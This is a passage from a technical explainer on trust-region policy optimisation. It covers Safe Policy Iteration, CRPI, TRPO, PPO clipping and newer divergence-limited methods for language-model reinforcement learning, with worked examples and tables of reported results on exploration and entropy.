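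They also propose versions with a separate α for each state, or for each action in each state. These can leave the policy unchanged wherever the candidate looks worse, but they rely on a looser bound. The first test was a chain of 50 states with a reward in two of them, where a move succeeds with probability 0.9. Given exact values, the version with a single α reached the optimum in 44 updates and the others took more than 100. Ordinary policy iteration, which always switches completely, needed only one update, since caution has no benefit when the agent knows the values exactly.

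The ranking changed when values were estimated from samples. Metelli and colleagues ran each method ten times on a four-state chain with γ = 0.5, an error tolerance of 0.05 and a best possible return of 1.8. In these runs, even the single-α version used worst-case limits for D and S, because measuring a maximum over states takes many samples.

| Method | Updates | Final return | Transitions per update | Transitions in total |
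|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative policy iteration | 262 | 1.59 | 1.9 million | 507 million |
| Safe Policy Iteration, single α | 16.5 | 1.60 | 1.9 million | 32 million |
| Safe Policy Iteration, one α per state | 15 | 1.80 | 13.3 million | 199 million |

The per-state version used six times as much data as the single-α version but was the only one to reach the optimum. The others stopped about 11% short of it, when the remaining mean advantage fell below the tolerance. Even the method that used the least data needed 32 million transitions to learn a problem with four states and two actions, so a robot could not collect as many samples as the theory requires.

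For larger problems, the researchers chose smaller samples by hand and gave up the formal guarantee. In a simplified blackjack game with 260 states, they also lowered γ to 0.8 to make the penalty less severe. In that game, policy iteration kept switching among three mediocre strategies, while the cautious methods settled on better ones.

On another four-state chain, with values approximated by a simple formula, policy iteration alternated between two poor policies. Both versions of Safe Policy Iteration found the optimum, and so did conservative policy iteration with a fixed α of 0.5, which reached it very quickly. But the researchers had picked 0.5 after comparing four settings, which on a real machine would mean running the bad settings too.

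### Extending the guarantee to approximate values

The proofs for both methods require accurate values for essentially every state and action. The agent can't get these in a large problem, because it has to use a neural network or a formula with fewer parameters than there are state–action pairs. In *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025) recover a weaker guarantee with an algorithm called Conservative Reliable Policy Iteration (CRPI).

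CRPI starts with an estimate f(s, a) of the expected return after each action, and at every update it requires

previous estimate ≤ f(s, a) ≤ reward + γ × expected f at the next step

The right-hand inequality keeps f from exceeding the true value, because applying it repeatedly replaces more and more of the estimate with actual rewards, until only the true value remains on the right. Among the functions that satisfy both conditions, CRPI picks the one farthest from the previous estimate. Checking the conditions exactly requires the transition probabilities, so the basic algorithm needs a model of the environment.

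The update again mixes the current policy with the candidate that looks best according to f. The step has the same form as in Safe Policy Iteration, but it uses f in place of the true values and, in most cases, includes a correction for the remaining slack in the right-hand inequality. If f is exact, the two rules are the same.

The guarantee compares the new policy with f instead of with the old policy's true return. Suppose the current policy earns 50 and f certifies only 40. If the bound guarantees an improvement of 3, the next policy earns at least 43, which could still be a drop of 7. The certified level never falls, but this is useful for safety only if f is close to the true return. How close it can get depends on the approximator, and if the approximator cannot represent a better f, learning may stall.

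Eshwar and colleagues tested CRPI on two small problems with linear approximators. One was an inventory task with 50 stock levels and 50 order sizes, and the other was a 50-state chain. They compared it with conservative policy iteration, Safe Policy Iteration and RPI, a version of CRPI that uses the same estimates but switches completely to each candidate policy. RPI had the best average results on both tasks. CRPI was competitive, though its results varied more in the inventory task, where some of its runs beat RPI. Conservative policy iteration did poorly on the chain because it learned slowly.

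In the inventory task, the two older methods estimated returns very accurately but still ended with worse policies. The advantage therefore seems to come more from the pessimistic estimates than from the small steps. The paper's simulated-robot experiments don't show which matters more, because they used a variant of RPI rather than CRPI.

### Sampling error and batch size

The agent estimates the direction of each update from a limited number of trials, and a smaller step cannot correct a wrong direction, as the auction experiments showed. For a policy-gradient method, a small update changes the return by roughly the learning rate times the dot product of the estimated and true gradients, so the learning rate affects the size of the change but not its sign.

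In 2017, Papini, Pirotta and Restelli, in *Adaptive Batch Size for Safe Policy Gradients*, measured how often updates improved the policy in a simple control task. The agent had to keep a number close to zero without large corrections, and its policy had a single adjustable parameter, so an update could only raise or lower it. They varied the learning rate and the batch size, which is the number of trials behind each update. The table gives the share of updates that raised the return:

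| Learning rate | 100 trials | 1,000 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50% | 53% | 96% |
| 0.0001 | 51% | 73% | 100% |
| 0.00001 | 56% | 82% | 99% |
| 0.000001 | 58% | 84% | 100% |

With 100 trials per update, barely more than half of the updates improved the return, even after a thousandfold cut in the learning rate. With 10,000 trials, nearly every update did. But a large batch is not enough if the learning rate is too high. When the policy's actions were twice as noisy, updates from 10,000 trials improved the return only 24% of the time at the largest learning rate and every time at the three smaller rates.

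A gradient estimate can be nearly right in size and still useless. An agent that has never reached a reward estimates a gradient of zero. Kakade and Langford point out that if the true gradient is tiny, zero is a close estimate of its length but contains no information about its direction.

Papini and colleagues choose the learning rate and batch size together to maximize the guaranteed gain per trial. They assume that the estimation error falls with the square root of the number of trials. The best learning rate is then constant, at about a third of the best rate for an agent that knows the gradient exactly. The batch is just large enough to keep the error below about 28% of the estimated gradient. As the policy approaches an optimum, the gradient shrinks, and each time it halves, the agent needs four times as many trials. The agent therefore becomes more careful by collecting more data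 rather than by lowering the learning rate.

Requiring more confidence also lowers performance. With one of the error bounds, average performance was −10.6 when the guarantee for each update had to hold with a probability of 5%, and −11.8 when it had to hold with 95%. The 2017 results apply to policies that draw actions from a bell curve. The 2019 paper extends them to a wider class, including the softmax policies that are common for discrete actions.

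### The arithmetic of a whole run

A smaller step reduces the error of each update but requires more updates to cover the same distance. Suppose the agent has to move a fixed distance in policy space, such as changing the robot's long-stride probability from 0.2 to 0.8. Each update moves the policy by order √δ with an error of order δ, so the number of updates grows as 1/√δ and their total error is of order √δ. Dividing δ by 100 therefore requires ten times as many updates, each with a hundredth of the error, which reduces the total error to a tenth.

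The two-state cost problem follows this pattern closely. Let the agent lower its probability of playing b from 0.1 to 0.05 in equal cuts, again with γ = 0.9:

| Cut per update | Updates | Largest KL in one update | Sum of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.00094 | 0.0028 |
| 0.001 | 50 | 0.000010 | 0.00028 |

The actual saving is 0.056 in every row. Only the amount by which the surrogate overestimates it changes.

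These sums account for the shift in states but not for sampling error. If every update uses a fresh batch of the same size, making ten times as many updates also means using ten times as much data. Random errors in the separate batches then partly cancel, though a consistent bias in the value estimates doesn't. The whole path can therefore be more accurate even though no single update is.

If the agent starts out unsafe, the extra trials that small steps require lead to more failures. Papini and colleagues note that small steps prevent harmful updates but result in poor overall performance in the long run. Suppose the robot falls in 30% of its trials at first and in 5% once it has learned, with the rate declining evenly in between, and that each update uses 100 trials. If learning takes 10 updates, the robot falls 175 times while learning. If it takes 100 updates, the robot falls 1,750 times.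 Over the same 10,000 trials, the faster learner would fall only 625 times, including the falls after it had finished learning.

Even with 11 disastrous updates, each followed by a full batch of falls, the fast learner would still fall fewer times in total than the slow one. Small steps reduce the total number of failures only if the starting policy is already fairly safe or if large steps go wrong very often. If a single fall can destroy the robot, neither step size helps, because the robot would probably fall within the first few trials under the starting policy.

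## How algorithms enforce the limit in practice

Practical algorithms take far larger steps than the bounds can certify. TRPO measures the KL divergence of each step and shortens the step if it exceeds δ. Its successor PPO only removes the incentive to move further from the old policy, which takes less computation but doesn't ensure that the new policy stays close to it. Most reinforcement learning on language models uses descendants of PPO, and several methods from 2026 try to restore a limit on measured divergence.

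### Why TRPO uses a hard limit

The theory penalises the largest KL divergence across states so heavily that the steps would be tiny. A smaller penalty allows larger steps, but Schulman and colleagues found it hard to choose one that worked reliably. For small steps, the best update under a fixed penalty is proportional to the advantages. If every reward doubles, the parameters move twice as far and the KL divergence quadruples. The scale of the advantages differs between tasks and changes as the agent learns, so a fixed penalty can be too strong early in training and too weak later.

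A hard limit removes this dependence. If every reward doubles, the best policy within a KL divergence of δ stays the same.

The other change was to limit the average KL divergence instead of the largest, which would have required a separate constraint for every state.

### One TRPO update

Let x be the change in the policy's parameters. For a small x, the surrogate rises by about gᵀx, where g is its gradient at the current policy. The average KL divergence is about ½xᵀHx, where the Fisher matrix H contains the second derivatives of the KL divergence with respect to the parameters. There is no linear term because the KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when x = 0. The agent therefore solves a simpler problem:

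maximise gᵀx, subject to ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

The best direction is H⁻¹g. Multiplying by H⁻¹ shortens the movement along parameters that strongly affect the action probabilities and lengthens it along those that hardly matter. A step of t times H⁻¹g has a KL divergence of about ½t²gᵀH⁻¹g. Setting this equal to δ gives the length:

t = √(2δ / (gᵀH⁻¹g))

The predicted gain is √(2δgᵀH⁻¹g), which grows with √δ, as in the earlier analysis.

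Suppose the robot's policy has one parameter, the log-odds of a long stride, and consider only the upright state. The advantages, +8 and −2, differ by 10. If the probability of a long stride is 0.2, the gradient g is 10 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and the Fisher matrix H is the single number 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Then H⁻¹g is 10, gᵀH⁻¹g is 16 and, for δ = 0.01, t is about 0.035. The log-odds rise by 10t, or about 0.35, which raises the probability of a long stride from 0.2 to 0.263.

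The actual KL divergence of this step is 0.0107, slightly over the limit, because the quadratic formula is only approximate. TRPO corrects this with a line search. It recomputes the surrogate and the KL divergence on the batch and shortens the step by a constant factor until the surrogate improves and the KL divergence is within δ. With a factor of 0.8, one cut brings the robot's probability to 0.249 and the KL divergence to 0.0068, and the agent accepts the step. Schulman and colleagues report that without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that ruined the policy.

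For a neural network, H is too large to store or invert. In "Trust Region Policy Optimization", the policy for a simulated one-legged hopper had 4,806 parameters, so H would have 23 million entries, and for the Atari policies it would have over a billion. TRPO instead uses the conjugate gradient method, which approximates H⁻¹g by multiplying H by a series of vectors. Ten of these products were enough, and computing them on a tenth of the data took about as much computation as the gradient itself.

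### What the approximations give up

| Approximation | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| A hand-picked δ replaces the theoretical penalty | The proof that every update raises the return |
| The average KL replaces the largest | A direct limit on changes in rarely visited states |
| Linear and quadratic formulas replace the surrogate and the KL | Very little, because the line search checks the actual values |
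| A batch of states replaces the true distribution | Certainty that the KL is within δ outside the batch |
| Conjugate gradient replaces an exact H⁻¹g | Some progress per update, because the direction is slightly off |
| Estimated advantages replace true ones | Protection against a step in the wrong direction |

Choosing δ by hand weakens the theoretical guarantee of improvement the most, because at the usual settings the possible error exceeds any possible return. The line search does not protect against bad advantage estimates, since it checks each step using the same estimates that produced it.

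### The 2015 experiments

Schulman and colleagues tested TRPO on a simulated swimmer, hopper and two-legged walker, and on the classic task of balancing a pole on a cart. They set δ to 0.01 throughout and averaged five runs of each algorithm. Two versions of TRPO, which differed in how they sampled actions, solved all four tasks. Training for the hopper and the walker took 200 updates of a million simulated steps each, which would be long for a physical robot.

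The most informative comparison was with the natural gradient, an older method that moves in the same direction, H⁻¹g, but uses a fixed penalty instead of a KL limit. The researchers tried step sizes a factor of three apart and kept the one that performed best. The natural gradient did well on the pole and swimmer tasks but never produced a hopping or walking gait that moved forward. This supports using a hard limit rather than a fixed penalty, though the evidence comes from only two of the four tasks.

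The evidence for limiting the average KL divergence is weaker. A version that limited the largest KL divergence was practical only for the pole-balancing task, where it learned somewhat more slowly. Schulman and colleagues conclude that the two limits have similar effects. But the pole-balancing policy was linear with six parameters, so it had much less room than a network with thousands of parameters to change drastically in one state while staying the same elsewhere.

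TRPO was also trained once on each of seven Atari games. On four of them, at least one of its two versions beat deep Q-learning, a leading method at the time. A method that combined tree search with supervised training did best on all seven.

### Clipping in PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* to match TRPO's reliability without the Fisher matrix or the line search. PPO takes many ordinary gradient steps on the same batch. Let w be the ratio π′(a|s)/π(a|s) for a recorded action, and let c be the clip range, usually 0.2. The action contributes this amount to the objective:

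min(wA, clip(w, 1−c, 1+c) × A)

The clip function replaces any w outside the range with the nearest end of the range, here 0.8 or 1.2.

In the robot's upright state, a recorded long stride has an advantage of 8. As the new policy raises the probability of a long stride from 0.2 to 0.24, w rises from 1 to 1.2 and the contribution rises from 8 to 9.6. Above a probability of 0.24, the contribution stays at 9.6, so these records stop pushing the probability up.

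The batch also contains short steps, with an advantage of −2. When the probability of a long stride is 0.24, the probability of a short step has fallen only from 0.8 to 0.76, a ratio of 0.95. The gradient from the short-step records keeps lowering that probability until the ratio reaches 0.8, when the robot takes a short step with probability 0.64 and a long stride with probability 0.36. The KL divergence is then 0.061, six times TRPO's usual limit. Beyond that point the objective is flat, so a long-stride probability of 0.9 scores the same as 0.36, and the gradient does not correct a step that overshoots.

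Clipping leaves the gradient in place if an action has become more likely despite a negative advantage, or less likely despite a positive one, so the agent can still undo such mistakes. *KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that PPO's gradient equals that of a KL-penalised objective with a separate coefficient for each sample. The coefficient is zero until clipping takes effect, then jumps to the value that cancels the sample's gradient. This equivalence doesn't mean that clipping limits the KL divergence, because the coefficient is negative for actions with a positive advantage, and a real penalty needs a positive coefficient.

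In the 2017 tests, clipping beat the alternatives. Schulman and colleagues ran each variant three times on seven simulated robot tasks and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, compared with −0.39 for no limit. The best fixed penalty averaged 0.72, and the best adaptive penalty averaged 0.74. The adaptive penalty doubles when the KL divergence exceeds 1.5 times its target and halves when the divergence falls below the target divided by 1.5.

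### Whether clipping holds the policy in place

Some later papers still treat clipping as a trust region. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) assumes that every ratio stays within the clip range and derives a KL limit of about c²/2, or 0.02 at the usual setting. The KL divergence was about 0.02 in the first PPO update on the hopper task, but the assumption fails in the robot example, where the ratio for a long stride reaches 1.8. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) derives a looser limit of −ln(1−c), or 0.22, from the same assumption and acknowledges that clipping alone doesn't ensure the assumption holds.

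Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that all ratios equal 1 at the start of an update, so clipping does not affect the first gradient step. That step can move the policy well outside the clip range, because its size depends on the optimiser and the steepness of the surrogate. When they trained PPO on a simulated humanoid, its largest ratios consistently exceeded 1.2, but with well-tuned settings the average KL divergence stayed comparable to TRPO's.

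They then asked how much clipping contributes to performance. The standard PPO code contains nine additions that have little to do with clipping, such as rescaled rewards, normalised observations and a learning rate that falls over time. The researchers trained at least 80 agents for each average reward in this table:

| Method | Additions | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
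| PPO | No | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO without clipping | Yes | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | No | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO | Yes | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

The additions mattered more than the choice between PPO and TRPO. PPO earned somewhat less reward without clipping than with it on the walker and hopper tasks, and about the same on the humanoid task.

Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each method, whereas the 2017 comparison gave every variant the same one, which may explain why its score of −0.39 seems to contradict their result. Without clipping, the best learning rates for the policy were about five to eight times lower than for standard PPO. A small learning rate can therefore provide much of the limit on policy changes that a trust region would. In the same search, the best values of δ for TRPO were between 0.04 and 0.13, which allow larger trust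 regions than the 0.01 used in 2015.

*On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) reports that PPO without clipping, at a small learning rate, kept the average KL divergence within bounds on all eight simulated robot tasks. In *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies*, Sun, Ellis and colleagues (2023) found that the probability ratios between the new and old policies stayed within a fixed range under TRPO but grew without bound under PPO. These findings are compatible because a few actions can have very large ratios while the average KL divergence stays small.

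Clipping may still be a good default. Colletti and Holzinger cite a study by Andrychowicz and colleagues, who trained more than 250,000 agents and recommended PPO's clipped objective over four others. The study did not include a version with only a KL penalty. Colletti and Holzinger also cite Hsu and colleagues, who found that a KL penalty did as well as clipping or better outside the usual robot benchmarks.

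Many implementations also stop reusing a batch once the measured KL divergence passes a threshold. Because this check comes after the update, the policy has already crossed the threshold by the time they stop. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) adds that a small KL divergence on a few samples doesn't guarantee a small one over the whole distribution.

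Other methods change the objective so that it pushes the policy back towards the trust region. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) reverses the incentive outside the region, using the KL divergence to determine when to do so. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) attributes the policy's departure from the region to PPO's zero gradients beyond the clip boundary. It replaces the flat part of the objective with a quadratic penalty whose optimum lies exactly at that boundary, so the gradient beyond it points inwards.

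### Measured limits for language models

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and for many of them the ratio is a poor measure of how much the policy has changed. Qi and colleagues compare two changes. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it. If another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81 and PPO does not clip it. With all other tokens grouped together, the KL divergence is about 0.0095 for the rise and 0.18 for the fall. TRPO's limit of 0.01 would therefore allow the rise and reject the fall, and this difference from PPO affects how much the model explores.

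Total variation is half the average of |w−1| over all tokens. PPO in effect checks |w−1| only for the sampled token. Qi and colleagues' alternative, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), estimates the divergence itself. It blocks an update only if the estimate exceeds a threshold and the update would move the sampled token's probability further from its old value. Storing all the probabilities would take too much memory, so the simplest version treats all tokens except the sampled one as a single group. The estimated total variation is then the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. A version that tracked the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same.

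Grouping tokens can lower the measured divergence but never raise it. For example, if the sampled token keeps its probability while two others swap theirs, the simple version measures zero divergence.

Qi and colleagues tested whether language models need such a limit by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve. A stable method should reach a perfect score on these problems. Methods without a trust region collapsed, even though learning rates in this field are often as low as one millionth. Small learning rates were enough to keep the simulated robots' policies close, but that result doesn't carry over to language models.

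One cause of the failed runs is that the software that generates text and the software that trains the model compute slightly different probabilities from the same parameters. This mismatch grew during those runs. It also matters which set of probabilities the limit measures change from. DPPO was stable when it used the probabilities that had generated the text, but collapsed when it used the ones recomputed by the trainer, which is the common practice.

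A very loose limit was enough to prevent the collapse. The researchers blocked only updates that penalised a token whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These were at most 0.5% of all updates, but blocking them kept training stable. A threshold of 0.8 did not. A total variation of 0.5 is far too large for any bound to guarantee improvement, so the limit that prevents collapse is much looser than one that guarantees progress. In larger tests, on models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and more stably than the clipping methods.

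*Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) points out that DPPO still uses the sampled token's ratio to judge whether an update moves the policy away from the old policy. That ratio can give the wrong answer for the distribution as a whole. Instead of blocking updates, *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) uses a smooth penalty on the divergence, so there is still a corrective gradient outside the trust region. *BandPO* (2026) keeps the clipping but calculates a separate range for each token from its probability and a chosen divergence limit.

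### Generalized PPO

*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) classifies many of these methods by how they measure divergence and how they estimate it from a sampled token. The measures are total variation, KL, Hellinger and χ². A single-sample estimate uses only the ratio w, for example |w−1| for total variation or |ln w| for KL. An "atomic" estimate multiplies the single-sample estimate by the token's old probability. A binary estimate, as in DPPO, also counts the change in the combined probability of all other tokens.

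Several algorithms correspond to cells of the grid. GRPO, a widely used form of PPO that scores each answer against others to the same question, combines total variation with a single-sample estimate. DAPO, which lets ratios rise further than they can fall, is close to KL with a single-sample estimate, because requiring |ln w| to be at most 0.23 also gives an asymmetric range, with w between 0.79 and 1.26.

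The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B-Base, with every combination. The table gives average scores on four maths benchmarks, then on four coding benchmarks:

| Divergence | Single-sample | Binary | Atomic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 27.7 / 52.4 (GRPO) | 39.0 / 53.8 (DPPO) | 36.3 / 54.9 |
| Hellinger | 31.8 / 54.4 | 35.4 / 55.9 | 36.9 / 58.1 |
| χ² | 27.7 / 52.4 | 34.8 / 54.8 | 40.5 / 57.2 (RIPO) |
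| KL | 34.6 / 54.3 (DAPO) | 37.2 / 55.9 | 41.5 / 59.7 |

The untrained model scored 8.2 in maths and 28.3 in coding. KL with the atomic estimate did best on both, beating GRPO by 50% in maths and 14% in coding. Its lead over RIPO, an earlier method by several of the same researchers, is much smaller, and the table doesn't report variation across training runs. Cai and colleagues write that every binary or atomic version beat the strongest outside baseline, GMPO, which scored 35.1 and 54.4, but their table shows two exceptions, χ² with the binary estimate in maths and DPPO in coding.

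They also extend TRPO's theorem to all four divergences. Each divergence is at least some constant times the square of total variation, so limiting any of them also limits the error term. But the theorem requires the limit to hold for the whole distribution in every state, while the algorithm checks one sampled token at a time. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the algorithm that produced the scores.

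The scores also don't show that better measurement caused the gains. Cai and colleagues used the same threshold for all three estimates of a given divergence. Since a probability is at most 1, the atomic limit is always looser than the single-sample one, so the improvement may come partly from larger steps. With KL, the atomic threshold is 0.22. A token could rise from a probability of 0.09 to 0.9 without crossing it, because 0.09 × ln 10 is about 0.21, even though the total variation in that state would be at least 0.81.

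## What the limit does to exploration

A trust-region agent explores only through the randomness of its own policy. Limiting each update delays discoveries, because rare actions become more likely only slowly. It also keeps the agent trying actions that look bad for longer, which gives it more time to find out that some of them are good.

### How far one update can reach

Suppose an action has probability p in some state, and an update spends its whole KL allowance on making that action more likely. The cheapest way is to scale down all other actions by the same factor. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization*, show that the highest probability the action can reach, q, then satisfies

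p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln[(1−p)/(1−q)] = δ

This version puts the old policy first in the KL divergence. The table gives q for several starting points and for other limits. The last column shows where PPO's clip stops rewarding a further increase.

| Old probability | KL(π‖π′) ≤ 0.01 | KL(π‖π′) ≤ 0.001 | KL(π′‖π) ≤ 0.01 | PPO, ratio of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 1.05% | 0.14% | 0.38% | 0.012% |
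| 1% | 3.1% | 1.5% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 26.0% | 21.8% | 25.8% | 24% |
| 90% | 93.7% | 91.3% | 94.0% | no limit |

With a KL limit of 0.01, TRPO can triple the probability of an action that starts at 1% and multiply the probability of one that starts at 0.01% by a hundred. PPO allows every action's probability to change by the same factor, so it restricts rare actions much more tightly than TRPO does and doesn't restrict very common ones at all.

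If every update goes to its limit, an action with a probability of 1% needs 10 updates to pass 50% with δ = 0.01, about 30 with δ = 0.001, and 22 with PPO's clip. Starting from 0.01%, it needs 11 updates with δ = 0.01 and 47 with the clip.

### Actions the old policy never takes

For an action with probability zero, the equation reduces to −ln(1−q) = δ, so the action can gain at most 1−e^(−δ) in probability, which is very close to δ when δ is small. The agent has no data on such an action, so its probability can rise only as a side effect, for example when an update based on a similar state also changes the network's output in this one.

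If the new policy comes first in the KL divergence, an untried action can gain nothing. The best update under that limit has the form

π′(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) × exp(A(s, a)/η)

where η is a positive number chosen to meet the limit. The new policy is the old one reweighted, and zero times any weight is still zero. Walker, Reith-Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-based Model Predictive Control Using Trust Regions*, derive the same form for a controller that samples candidate plans, scores them by cost and updates the distribution it samples from.

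Exact zeros are uncommon because most neural-network policies give every action some probability. Under KL(π′‖π) ≤ 0.01, an action's probability could rise from one in a billion to 0.08% in a single update. But the agent would have to visit the state about a billion times to try that action once, so the lack of data restricts such actions more than the limit does.

These ceilings apply to a single state. Because TRPO limits only the average divergence over states, an untried action could reach a probability of 63% in a state that makes up 1% of the agent's visits.

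### Good strategies behind poor ones

An agent under a trust region explores gradually, starting from what it already does. A new behaviour begins as a rare variation and becomes more common only if it does better than average in the recorded data. A strategy that needs two unusual actions in a row can fail to become common because the first action looks bad without the second.

Suppose the robot can run only by leaning forwards and then taking a long stride. Staying upright earns a reward of 0, leaning and then striding earns 20, and leaning and then taking a short step earns −2. The robot leans in 20% of trials and strides after 5% of its leans. The average reward for leaning is then 0.05 × 20 − 0.95 × 2 = −0.9, so leaning looks worse than staying upright. Leaning is better only if the robot strides after more than one lean in eleven.

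In this example, the robot can discover running only if the step is limited. Without a limit, the policy that maximises the surrogate never leans, though it would always stride after a lean, so the robot never leans again and never runs. With a KL limit of 0.01 in each state, the first two updates lower the probability of leaning to 15% and then 10%, but raise the probability of striding after a lean to 8.7% and then 13%. Leaning is then worth about +0.9, so the robot leans more from the third update on.

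That calculation assumes exact advantages. Suppose instead that the robot strides after only 0.1% of its leans and each update uses 100 trials. The first batch has a 2% chance of containing a run. Without one, the robot's leans lead only to stumbles, so it leans less in the next batch. The robot almost stops leaning within about eight updates, and it has about a 6% chance of running even once before then.

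With δ = 0.001, the robot takes about 20 updates to stop leaning, and its chance of discovering a run rises to about 14%. The chance rises only because the robot keeps leaning for longer. Leaning usually fails, so the robot also stumbles about 150 times instead of 57.

### PPO's exploration failures

Wang and colleagues show that PPO's fixed clip can trap an agent even in a problem with a single decision. In their example, three actions earn rewards of 1, 0.5 and −50, and the agent starts by choosing them with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. Each update can raise a successful action's probability by at most 20% of its current value. The second-best action starts out more likely, so the agent tries it more often, and each success raises its probability further. On average, the probability of the best action falls to 17.6% after one update and to about 0.1% after six.

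In the proof, any positive reward counts as a success, however small. PPO normally scores actions against the policy's average, which should weaken the trap, because when an agent nearly always earns 0.5, the advantage of earning 0.5 again is close to zero.

PPO settled on a suboptimal action in three of ten runs with random starting policies, and in two of ten runs on a similar problem with a continuous range of actions. A plain policy-gradient method without clipping found the best action, which suggests that clipping caused PPO's failures.

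Their alternative, TRGPPO, calculates a separate clip range for each action from the equation above. It never makes the range narrower than PPO's, so it mainly gives rare actions more room. They compared the two on six simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each:

| Task | PPO | TRGPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 6,621 | 7,075 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,600 | 4,986 |
| Walker | 3,276 | 3,887 |
| Hopper | 2,849 | 3,201 |
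| Swimmer | 100.1 | 101.9 |
| Reacher | −6.7 | −7.9 |

On four of the tasks, TRGPPO needed 59% to 64% as many steps as PPO to reach a set reward. Its policies stayed more random than PPO's, with a similar KL divergence per update. Widening the clip range to 0.6 for every action failed on most tasks. The benefit came from loosening the limit only for actions whose probability could grow without changing the whole policy much.

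A trust region can also keep an agent stuck in a local optimum. Le, George and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Constrain Policy Optimization with Virtual Trust Region*, point out that the stuck policy becomes the centre of the next trust region, which pulls the next policy back towards it. They add a second trust region around a weighted combination of past policies, and tie the new policy more closely to whichever centre seems to perform better.

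On Pendulum, a simple balancing task, their method scored −133 and clipped PPO scored −591, each at its best setting. But a method with an adaptive KL penalty and only one trust region scored −148, so most of clipped PPO's deficit on this task must have another cause.

### Limiting change does not preserve randomness

Entropy measures how random a policy is in a given state:

H = −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

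A policy's entropy is zero if it always picks the same action, and highest if all actions are equally likely. A trust region limits how much entropy can change in one update but doesn't set a minimum. A policy that chooses evenly between two actions has an entropy of 0.69. With δ = 0.01, it can move to a 99-to-1 split, with an entropy of 0.056, in about ten updates without breaking the limit. Walker and colleagues therefore add a separate constraint that keeps entropy above a chosen minimum.

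Learning tends to reduce entropy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) discusses an estimate by Cui and colleagues that the change in entropy is roughly the negative of the covariance between an answer's log-probability and its advantage. If the likely answers earn the rewards, the policy becomes more concentrated. This is normal for an agent that has found the best behaviour, but it does harm if the agent stops varying its behaviour before finding it. Researchers who train language models call this failure entropy collapse.

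### The raised clip in DAPO

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports entropy collapse while training Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on maths questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and for some questions they were nearly identical. The paper attributes the collapse to the upper clip, because it limits increases in the probability of rare tokens but not of common ones. The tokens that reached the upper clip had an average probability below 20%.

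Clip-Higher, their remedy, raises the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28. A token with a probability of 1% can then reach 1.28% in one update and needs 16 updates instead of 22 to pass 50%. Yu and colleagues left the lower limit at 0.8 because reducing it would let updates push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero.

Clip-Higher kept entropy from collapsing. Adding it raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a maths competition, from 36% to 38%. Together with four other changes, it raised the score from 30% to 50%. Its share of that gain might have been different if the researchers had added the changes in another order.

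A looser clip helps only with tokens that appear in the data. If all 16 answers reach a point where a useful token has a 1% probability, there is a 15% chance that at least one answer uses it.

### Why the upper clip reduces randomness

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) explains why the two sides of the clip have opposite effects. At most points in a text, one token is far more likely than the rest. In one of the paper's models, the top token had a probability of at least 90% at 78% of positions before training, and at 92% of positions after 360 steps. Such a token can never exceed 1.2 times its old probability, so the upper clip mostly blocks increases in rare tokens, which lowers entropy. The lower clip mostly blocks decreases in rare tokens, which raises entropy.

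To isolate this effect, Park and colleagues trained models on random rewards, which give the models nothing to learn. Entropy still fell with the usual clip range of 0.2 on both sides. In a separate test, they switched each side of the clip on and off for one update, and the upper side changed entropy two to three times as much as the lower side.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on real maths rewards, three times with each setting. The table gives averages over four benchmarks, with the standard deviation across runs. "Solved at least once" is the share of problems with a correct answer among 32 attempts:

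| Setting | Solved at least once | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits (0.8 and 1.2) | 53.5% ± 2.7 | 38.0% ± 1.0 |
| No lower limit | 50.2% ± 4.7 | 35.6% ± 1.8 |
| No upper limit | 58.5% ± 2.6 | 38.2% ± 3.1 |

Without the upper limit, the model solved a wider range of problems but was no more accurate on a typical attempt. A second experiment, which tested 15 combinations of limits on a smaller model, showed the same pattern. Entropy was strongly associated with the share of problems solved at least once but had no clear relation to average accuracy.

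### Later tests of the raised clip

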